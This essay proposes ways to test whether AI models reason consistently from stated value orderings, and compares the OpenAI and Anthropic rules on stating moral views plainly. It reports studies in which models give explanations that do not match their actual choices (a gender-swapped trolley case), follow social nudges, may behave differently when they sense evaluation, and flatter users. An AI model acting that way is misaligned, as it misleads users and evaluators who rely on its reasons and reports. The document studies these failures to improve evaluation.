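An incomplete ordering lets her justify more choices about which attacks to leave out. Suppose A attacks B and C, and B attacks C, and she leaves out only A's attack on C. She can explain this by ranking C's value above A's and saying that she has no view on how B's value compares with either. No complete ordering explains it, because keeping the other two attacks means ranking A's value at least as high as B's, and B's at least as high as C's. A system that may declare two values unranked whenever it needs to can justify its choices in the same way, so it should list in advance the pairs it cannot rank.

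Each person's report may be explainable on its own even when no shared framework explains them all. For example, if one person reports a cycle of three defeats and another reports none, no shared framework explains both, because the second person would have to rank the values in a circle to reject all three attacks. When no shared graph is given, Airiau and colleagues show that it is enough to pool all the reported attacks and check each person separately, which takes little computing time. The problem becomes NP-complete if people consider different sets of arguments and the number of values is capped at three or more.

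The same method can check one AI system over many cases. A reviewer would put all the cases into one graph with fixed labels and ask the system which objections fail in each. Suppose it lets safety override privacy in one case, privacy override trust in another, and trust override safety in a third. No single ordering explains all three answers, although each could be explained on its own. Passing the test shows only that some ordering could account for the answers, since the system may have reached them another way.

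### Whether models' reasons match what moved their answers

If a model's stated reasons reliably described what led to its answer, a reviewer could worry less about an ordering stated after the verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this for 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They call an explanation *faithful* if it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

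They took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, bank marketing and dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A model answered one question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second question, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

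(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, the score would be 20 percent. Averaged over all the datasets, the models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 percent, so their explanations carry information. A model's own explanation also helped predictors more than one from a different model that gave the same answer. But the score was lowest on the car dilemmas, at 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions. Mayne and colleagues note that this fits earlier work by Matton and colleagues, which found explanations less faithful on ethical issues.

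Some explanations were misleading. For between 5 and 15 percent of them, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one car dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Its stated principle justified the first answer but required it to stay on course in the second case too. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

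Random variation in the answers probably explains little of the gap. For two models, the researchers estimated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The limits were 77.8 and 91.0 percent, but the explanations reached only about 35 percent for both. These figures cover all the questions, however, so the answers to the car dilemmas might be more random.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied how moral reasons relate to choices within a single answer. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other language models then sorted more than 600 answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with about 20 percent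 for human adults. The models gave nearly the same kind of reason in every dilemma, so a principled tone is weak evidence of what decided a particular case.

Reasons and choices were associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but several models gave high-stage reasons for actions that fitted lower stages. That mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it.

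Responses to social pressure show more directly how reasons can be fitted to an answer. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examines what models do when a prompt nudges them by citing an authority or majority opinion. Of the reasoning it classifies on moral questions, 81.6 percent incorporated the nudge into the argument, and another 16.0 percent reached the correct conclusion, but the final answer followed the nudge. In the larger group, a reader would find an argument for the answer and no sign of a different conclusion.

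In a test on nine models, a change to the prompt cut how often they followed nudges towards a worse moral answer from 37.1 to 16.3 percent, and towards a better one from 36.8 to 17.2 percent. The models resisted nudges more, but did not get better at telling good nudges from bad ones.

A model's output can also describe resisting an influence that in fact affects its choice. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) adds a cue favouring one group to dilemmas about whom to treat first. Sometimes the cue backfired and shifted the model's choices away from that group, often with explicit reasoning about fairness or discrimination. That reasoning may match the choice, but a reviewer would see the cue's effect only by comparing answers with and without it.

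The models' arguments can still be valid despite these findings. A doctor who prescribes a drug out of habit can give a sound argument for it, and a patient can check that argument without knowing about the habit. But a reviewer cannot use the stated reasons to predict a model's next answer, so she has to look at that answer itself.

### Building a harder test

The system should state its ordering of values before it sees the case. Once it has read about the infected patient, it can choose an ordering to fit its answer, and pressure in the prompt can also affect the ordering. The reviewer should therefore ask for the ordering separately and record any ties or unranked pairs.

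Thinking about values first may also improve what the system does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that asking Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 to consider what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards their own moral judgments, more than a non-moral task of the same length did. For OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect (range 18 to 64 percent). However, OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the length limit in only 8 percent of runs. Naming one norm is also easier than ranking several, so this is only indirect support for stating an ordering.

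Someone other than the system or its developer should set the graph and the labels, because one label determines whether T has any support. Agarwal and Choudhury had two annotators judge each of their human-written dilemmas and revised those on which the annotators disagreed. For a contested case, two teams could each build a graph separately and publish both. If T follows from the stated ordering on one graph and is indefensible on the other, the reviewer learns that the verdict depends on what W is about.

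The cases should be new to the system, just as researchers should test a theory of past legal decisions on new cases. Some should be cases where the stated ordering leads to an answer that the system tends to avoid, or that its developer or the user would rather avoid. For example, a test of a system that ranks honesty above loyalty should include a case where honesty embarrasses the company that built it.

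Cases should come in pairs that differ only in something the ordering ignores. Swapping the genders of the people in the road exposed the gap in GPT-5.2's explanation. The pairs could also differ in who tells the story, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral verdicts shift with the narrator's point of view even when the conflict stays the same.

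The system has to keep the same ordering from one case to the next, as the challenger in Bench-Capon's persuasion game has to keep to a declared preference. This requirement can rule out most patterns of verdicts. Three values have six complete orderings. Ten cases with two possible verdicts each have 1,024 patterns of verdicts, and at most six of those fit an ordering. A list of 16 values, like the one Chiu and colleagues used, has about 21 trillion orderings, so with fewer than 45 cases, counting alone doesn't show that any pattern is ruled out. A particular pattern can fail much sooner if its verdicts rank the values in a cycle, but a shorter list of values makes the test stricter.

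The ordering should also be hard to match by guessing. Someone tossing a coin would match a stated ordering in at least 15 of 20 two-sided cases only about 2 percent of the time. The 20 cases need a mix of verdicts, however, because a system that always protects privacy would match a privacy-first ordering perfectly without weighing anything. Models can follow a short ordering when given one. In Agarwal and Choudhury's Chinese dilemmas, GPT-5-mini resolved at least 91.8 percent as instructed for every pair of values, whichever of the two was ranked first.

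Finally, the reviewer should report how many orderings support the verdict and which comparisons between values it depends on. For the infection case, the report might read: "The system ranked safety above privacy and privacy above trust, and advised telling the partner, which follows from this ranking. Two of the six possible orderings support that advice, both of which put safety first. If the argument about testing is treated as concerning safety, no ordering supports it."

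The share measures how far the verdict depends on the ranking. It is not the probability that the verdict is right, because the orderings need not be equally reasonable. The share also depends on how finely the modeller divides the values. If she added a new objection to T with its own value and no reply, T's share would fall from a third to a quarter, although nobody had changed their mind about safety. The share is therefore hard to interpret without the graph.

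### A consistent but abhorrent ordering

A system could state that it ranks the clinic's income above its patients' lives, advise the clinic to hide an outbreak, and pass every part of this test. It could also do more harm than a system that switches between several decent answers, because it would apply its ranking consistently.

Defenders can compare the test to checking whether an argument is valid, which does not show whether its premises are true. The test is still useful because the system must state its worst premise where anyone can object to it. But many people would read "passed" as approval, so a reviewer who stops at the test is likely to mislead them.

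She should judge the ordering separately, on grounds from outside the test. One possibility, as in the tax debate, is to admit only some orderings. People who disagree about privacy and safety could still agree that income must not outrank life. The proposal then lets verdicts vary with the ordering only within limits, and it works as far as people can agree on those limits. Where they can't, a reviewer who rejects an ordering is taking a side in the dispute.

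### Learning an ordering by judging cases

The test may also penalize honest reasoners. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described *reflective equilibrium*, a method in which we compare our principles with our judgments about particular cases and revise either until they fit. Someone who reasons this way may not know how she ranks safety and privacy until she has thought about patients like this one. Airiau and colleagues assume that each person's preferences exist from the start and only need discovering, but the 2007 account by Bench-Capon and colleagues does not. If careful people reason as Rawls described, it is a mistake to require the ordering before they have considered the case.

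The reply is to let the system learn from some cases and test it on others. It can revise its ordering any number of times while it learns. It can still revise the ordering during testing, but the new ordering then applies to the earlier cases too, and the case that prompted the revision no longer counts as a test.

Suppose the system ranks safety above privacy and advises telling the partner. A landlord then asks the clinic whether a tenant has the infection, because the other tenants share a kitchen with him. The stated ordering favours telling the landlord, but the system's verdict is against it. If the system moves privacy above safety, it has to withdraw its advice about the partner. It can instead object that people do not catch this infection by sharing a kitchen. This objection removes the safety argument and leaves the ordering unchanged, and a reviewer can check whether the claim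 is true. If the system keeps both verdicts without such an objection, it fails the test.

An after-the-fact justification leaves a system's other answers unchanged, whereas an honest revision of its value ordering may change them. A reviewer can tell the two apart only if the ordering eventually stops changing. If the system revises its ordering after every case, no version is tested on enough new cases to pass or fail. The reviewer can then report only that the system has no stable ordering, or that its ordering depends on the situation in ways nobody has described.

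### An ordering chosen for its verdict

A system that states its ordering before its verdict may still have chosen the verdict first. A developer who wants the clinic's assistant to protect confidentiality can anticipate questions about partners and have the assistant announce that privacy ranks above everything else. The proof shows how to find such an ordering for almost any answer.

But a ranking chosen for one verdict has consequences in other cases. If the assistant also protects privacy when a patient threatens to hurt his partner, the developer has to defend that answer, and if it doesn't, the assistant has broken its stated ordering. Once the assistant follows the ordering even when the results are unwelcome, the original motive matters less, just as a law binds a politician who voted for it out of self-interest.

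This reply fails if the system follows its ordering only while somebody is testing it. Mayne and colleagues saw signs, which they call rare, that models recognised they were being evaluated. A reviewer can reduce the problem by taking some cases from ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test, and comparing the system's answers with the ordering it stated earlier. Ordinary conversations are not designed to set particular values against each other, so she would need many more of them to find a broken commitment, and someone would still have to draw and label a graph for each.

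## Published rules for AI models: when a moral claim may be stated without hedging

When a clinic's assistant states the value ranking behind its advice about a patient's partner, a doctor can see where she might disagree. But if someone asked the assistant whether slavery was wrong and it replied that this depends on how much you value liberty, most people would think it had malfunctioned. Developers therefore need rules for when a model should state a moral view plainly and when it should qualify it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs.

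### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The version published on October 29, 2026, whose changes are explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency (people's ability to choose and act for themselves) and care. According to Infobae's news report *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI kept its rule that models should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

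*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer gives both the supporters' case, that the decision checks the agencies' power, and the critics' case, that it weakens expert regulation. The bad answer takes the critics' side because of the user's party. His party may be a clue to how he ranks the values involved, but he has not asked to hear only the arguments that succeed under that ranking.

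OpenAI does not want its models to be neutral about everything. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented an earlier version of the spec as a commitment to people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. According to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*, a Russian-language news report, that version also required models to keep clear moral positions on matters such as misinformation and causing harm. Thezvi finds the 2026 version similar in philosophy and practice, so this exception probably still holds.

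Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with deep moral and political differences. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If asked directly, it may decline to give its opinion while admitting that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution also warns against false balance and against being deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

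Both companies want plain answers about serious wrongs and balanced answers where reasonable people disagree, and the model has to work out which kind of question it faces. Thezvi complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

### Three claims under a more exact rule

Value-based argumentation suggests a more exact rule. A model may state a moral claim without hedging only if every audience accepts the argument for it. Otherwise, the model should name the value ranking the claim depends on.

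A comment on the 2024 Spec, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, proposed something similar. The commenter considered presenting "both sides" a crude solution and wanted models to separate factual claims from value judgments and point out conflicts between values. OpenAI already asks for something like the second half of the rule in personal decisions. Infobae describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets her correct it.

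Suppose the argument that slavery is wrong promotes liberty. Slave owners objected that abolition would take away their property, and this objection defeats the argument for any audience that ranks property above liberty. The argument therefore needs a defence that also promotes property, such as the abolitionists' reply that slavery steals people's labour from them. This reply defeats the owners' objection under either ranking, so every audience accepts that slavery is wrong.

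Another objection is that abolition would cause disorder. It introduces a new value, order, and needs its own reply, such as that slavery keeps order only by constant violence. Without that reply, the claim is accepted under only three of the six rankings of liberty, property and order. The model would then have to say that slavery is wrong if liberty matters more than order.

The claim can also pass for a bad reason. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Compensation answers the owners' property objection, so every audience would accept the claim even if the modeller left out the abolitionists' reply. But slavery would have been wrong even if nobody had paid the owners.

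Whether the claim "Hal may take the insulin" can be stated without hedging depends on the argument graph, as the earlier versions of the case showed. A model doesn't need to name a value ranking to say that Hal may take the insulin if Carla has plenty, and Hal can check whether she does. The model has to name a ranking when it says whether he must pay her.

*Voluntary euthanasia is permissible.* In voluntary euthanasia, a doctor ends the life of a dying patient at her request. The argument for it promotes autonomy, and the argument that doctors must not kill promotes life. The two attack each other, like the arguments in the tax debate. A third argument, that legal euthanasia would put pressure on frail patients who feel they are a burden, promotes protection of the vulnerable and attacks the case for euthanasia. An audience then accepts euthanasia only if it ranks autonomy above both other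 values, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. If doctors can reliably detect such pressure, that answers the third argument, and audiences with three of the six rankings accept euthanasia. Whether doctors can do so is largely a factual question, and the Netherlands and Belgium, which legalised euthanasia in 2002, can provide evidence.

The model should therefore say that voluntary euthanasia is permissible if a dying patient's choice matters more than preserving life, and if doctors can detect pressure on her. Some opponents would reject even this summary, because they think that killing a patient destroys her autonomy and so cannot respect it. Their objection promotes the same value as the case for euthanasia, so ranking autonomy first does not answer it, and the model has to report it separately.

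| Claim | Under the exact rule | Probable answer under the developers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong | Plain, if each objection has a reply based on the same value | Plain |
| Hal may take the insulin | Plain, if Carla has plenty; name the ranking for payment | Advice that mentions Carla's supply and the debt to her |
| Voluntary euthanasia is permissible | Name the ranking of autonomy and life | A balanced account of the main positions |

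The rules give similar answers for different reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic consider the subject and who disagrees about it. The exact rule depends on whether every objection has an answer in its own terms, so a model that follows it must answer the slave owner's objections before it can say without hedging that slavery is wrong. Under Anthropic's rule, the model can say so immediately, because no reasonable, informed person still defends slavery.

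The exact rule is more informative about euthanasia. A balanced account can list what religious groups, doctors and patients' organisations believe without telling the reader which values they rank differently. A reader who learns that the dispute is mainly between autonomy and life can ask herself which she puts first.

### Too strict and too lax

If every argument has its own value, any argument that is attacked will be unacceptable to some audience, so the exact rule can require a qualification for almost any claim. For example, the claim that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun promotes the prevention of suffering. Suppose someone objects that he enjoys it. If his enjoyment counts as a separate value, an audience that ranks it first accepts the objection and rejects the claim. The model would have to say that kicking the dog is wrong if the dog's suffering matters more than his fun. That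 conditional is true, but a person who hears it will think the model regards the question as open.

A user could exploit this by raising an objection that promotes a value nobody has mentioned. The model must then either find a reply that promotes the same value or withdraw its plain statement. The earlier tests of nudges showed that models already tend to adjust their moral reasoning to social pressure. If any new value could force a model to qualify its claim, giving in to that pressure would look principled.

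The rule is also too lax, because every audience accepts an argument that nobody has attacked. A model that builds its own graph may be allowed to state a claim without hedging only because it failed to think of an objection. For example, the rule would more readily let a model assert that a clinic must tell patients' partners if the model never considered whether patients would stop coming for tests.

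The obvious safeguard is to look for objections before treating a claim as unattacked. Developers could ask people who reject the claim to write their best arguments against it, then ask them whether the graph represents those arguments accurately. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that the position's supporters would endorse. The search would never be complete, but a claim deserves more confidence if a serious attempt to refute it has failed than if nobody has examined it.

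Searching for objections makes the strictness worse, because each new objection may introduce a new value. The modeller therefore also needs a way to exclude the ordering that ranks a man's fun above a dog's pain.

### Which audiences count as reasonable

Bench-Capon calls an ordering of values "reasonable" if it ranks fact first, and he counts only reasonable orderings when deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable. We could also exclude orderings that no reasonable person would hold. An AI model could then say without hedging that kicking a dog is wrong.

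Excluding value orderings could also settle euthanasia, which is a problem. If the graph contains only autonomy and life, excluding either ordering leaves one audience and so one answer. The same danger arises whenever a restriction fixes the order of a critical pair, two values that every audience accepting the claim must rank in the same order. The dog example has this problem too, but the exclusion seems acceptable there because our reasons for it are stronger than any argument on the other side. The modeller still has to supply those reasons.

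Philosophers have tried to describe the reasonable audience without naming the verdicts it should reach. One attempt is Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's universal audience, which they admitted no speaker ever meets. Each speaker has to construct it from what he knows of other people, so conceptions of it differ between individuals and cultures. A speaker may also dismiss anyone who remains unconvinced as stupid or abnormal, but Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought he would make himself ridiculous if he dismissed too many people, or people who were too able.

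Christie, who supplied the argument about a poor Hal, developed this into the *ideal audience*, the reasonable people a lawyer or judge imagines persuading. He argued that some lasting disagreements between judges arise because they imagine this audience differently. If he is right, two judges who disagree can each sincerely believe that every reasonable person would agree with them. An AI model would have the same problem, because its idea of a reasonable person comes from its training data and from the people its developer chose to rate its answers.

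Rawls gave a more definite account in *Political Liberalism*. He described reasonable people as willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do, and as accepting that the burdens of judgment will leave careful people divided. He hoped that such people could reach an *overlapping consensus*, in which they all accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. The two audiences in Christie's four-argument version agree about Hal in this way, accepting the same conclusion for different reasons.

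Rawls's test excludes the slave owner without mentioning slavery, because he doesn't offer the people he enslaves terms they could accept as free and equal persons. It leaves euthanasia open, since people on both sides can offer each other fair terms. These are the results we wanted, and the reasons behind them also apply to many other questions. The test doesn't cover the dog, though, because it concerns how people cooperate with each other. Rawls also meant the consensus to cover only the basic principles of a just society, and most of the moral questions people ask a chatbot fall outside it.

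Even Rawls had trouble keeping his own verdicts out of the definition of "reasonable". In a footnote to *Political Liberalism*, he considered abortion in terms of three values: respect for human life, the reproduction of society over time and the equality of women. He wrote that any reasonable balance of these would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. That rules out as unreasonable every ordering that leads to the opposite conclusion, though many people who hold such orderings would propose fair terms of cooperation and keep them. Rawls later said that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument.

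A modeller can check whether a restriction on value orderings assumes its answer by writing down the reason for excluding an ordering and seeing whether it still makes sense to someone who does not know which claim it will affect. "The slave owner denies other people any say in the terms they live under" passes this check. "Nobody reasonable would let a patient suffer" fails because it presents a verdict on euthanasia as a description of people.

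### Who draws the line

When a model has many millions of users, its developer decides in practice which disagreements are reasonable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses unease about a related power. It argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of the good, the company would be ruling on morality very broadly. But a rule that separates clear wrongs from contested questions also requires some rulings, because leaving a question open is itself a decision when one side says it is settled.

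*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. This gives people outside the company some influence, though OpenAI chose what to ask and what to change. A survey also measures what people think, which may differ from what they could reasonably think. British property owners surveyed in 1750 might well have said slavery was acceptable.

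Alternatively, a developer could publish the list of excluded orderings with a reason for each. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic could state that its models treat as unreasonable any ordering that allows some people to own others. A critic who thought that an exclusion settled a question still in dispute could then object to that exclusion, instead of complaining that the model was biased. A developer would probably find the first ten entries easy to write and the next ten very hard, and the point where the difficulty began would show roughly where contested questions start for that company.

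### Agreement, truth and confidence

Even a perfect account of the reasonable audience would describe agreement, which is different from truth. In the *Politics*, Aristotle mentions critics who thought slavery contrary to nature, but argues that some people are slaves by nature. If a modeller had recorded only the arguments of slaveholders who agreed with Aristotle, every audience would have accepted slavery on her graph. In 1800, when slavery was openly disputed, a cautious model following the exact rule might have said that slavery was wrong if liberty mattered more than property. The claim that slavery is wrong was as true then as it is now, but more people accept it now.

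So the exact rule doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true. A moral realist may be very confident that autonomy outranks life, or the reverse. Disagreement gives her a reason to check her view, but she need not abandon it. Rawls himself took a side on a contested question in 1997, when he and five other philosophers unsuccessfully asked the US Supreme Court to recognise a right to assisted suicide, on the ground that people should make such personal decisions for themselves.

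A model should therefore not sound unsure of a moral claim just because it names the ranking of values the claim depends on. It can be almost certain that euthanasia is permissible *if* the patient's choice matters more than preserving life, and quite unsure whether doctors can detect pressure from relatives. If it writes that "some people believe that euthanasia may be acceptable", the reader can't tell whether it doubts the facts, the ranking or the argument, or is withholding its own view.

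A better answer would state the facts with as much confidence as the evidence supports and name the ranking without a "perhaps". If the model also gives its own opinion, it can say which value it puts first, so the reader can see where she might disagree. For example, it could say, "I would put the patient's choice first, so I think it is permissible. If you put preserving life first, the same facts support the opposite conclusion."

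Anthropic's reasons for reticence don't depend on doubt either. It points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, which is a reason to hold back even a correct opinion. This reason applies less to claims like "slavery is wrong", where people already agree and a vague answer would do more to change the public's view than a plain one. It is strong on euthanasia, where a model can respect it by naming the ranking of values without saying which value it prefers.

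The rule is therefore better for deciding when a model should explain the ranking of values to its listener than for deciding when it may be certain. It also lets a model state a claim plainly when some ordering rejects it, provided the model's developer has published a reason for not counting that ordering.

### How models take sides, and how users respond

According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, found that "significant gaps remain". It notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, which the Spec forbids. OpenAI attributed this partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

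Flattery affects moral answers too. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues described the same moral conflict to models from each party's point of view. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. A model that followed the exact rule could not do this, because no ranking of values lets an audience accept two arguments that attack each other. The model could state at most one of them without qualification. It could still tell each party what follows from their own ranking, but it would have to name the ranking, so both could see that it had endorsed neither of them.

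In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers higher and trusted the model more. A developer that trains on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward a model for adopting the user's ranking of values without saying so.

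Balanced answers can also win approval. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. The study measured how the answers looked to readers, not whether the ambivalence was justified, and some readers might also see no slant in an ambivalent answer about slavery.

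An older experiment suggests that an AI model that takes sides on a moral question can influence readers without their noticing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed one of its answers to each of 767 Americans. The participants' own judgments shifted towards the advice, although most said they would have judged the same way without it. People who don't notice that advice has influenced them are unlikely to ask which ranking of values it assumed.

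None of these experiments tested whether naming the ranking of values behind a verdict helps. Researchers could give people the same dilemma with a plain verdict, a balanced survey of opinions, or a verdict that names its ranking, and measure how much each answer changes their views. They should also ask participants which comparison of values the verdict depended on. If people who read the verdict with its ranking still follow it but can't name the comparison, naming the ranking protects them no better than a vague hedge.
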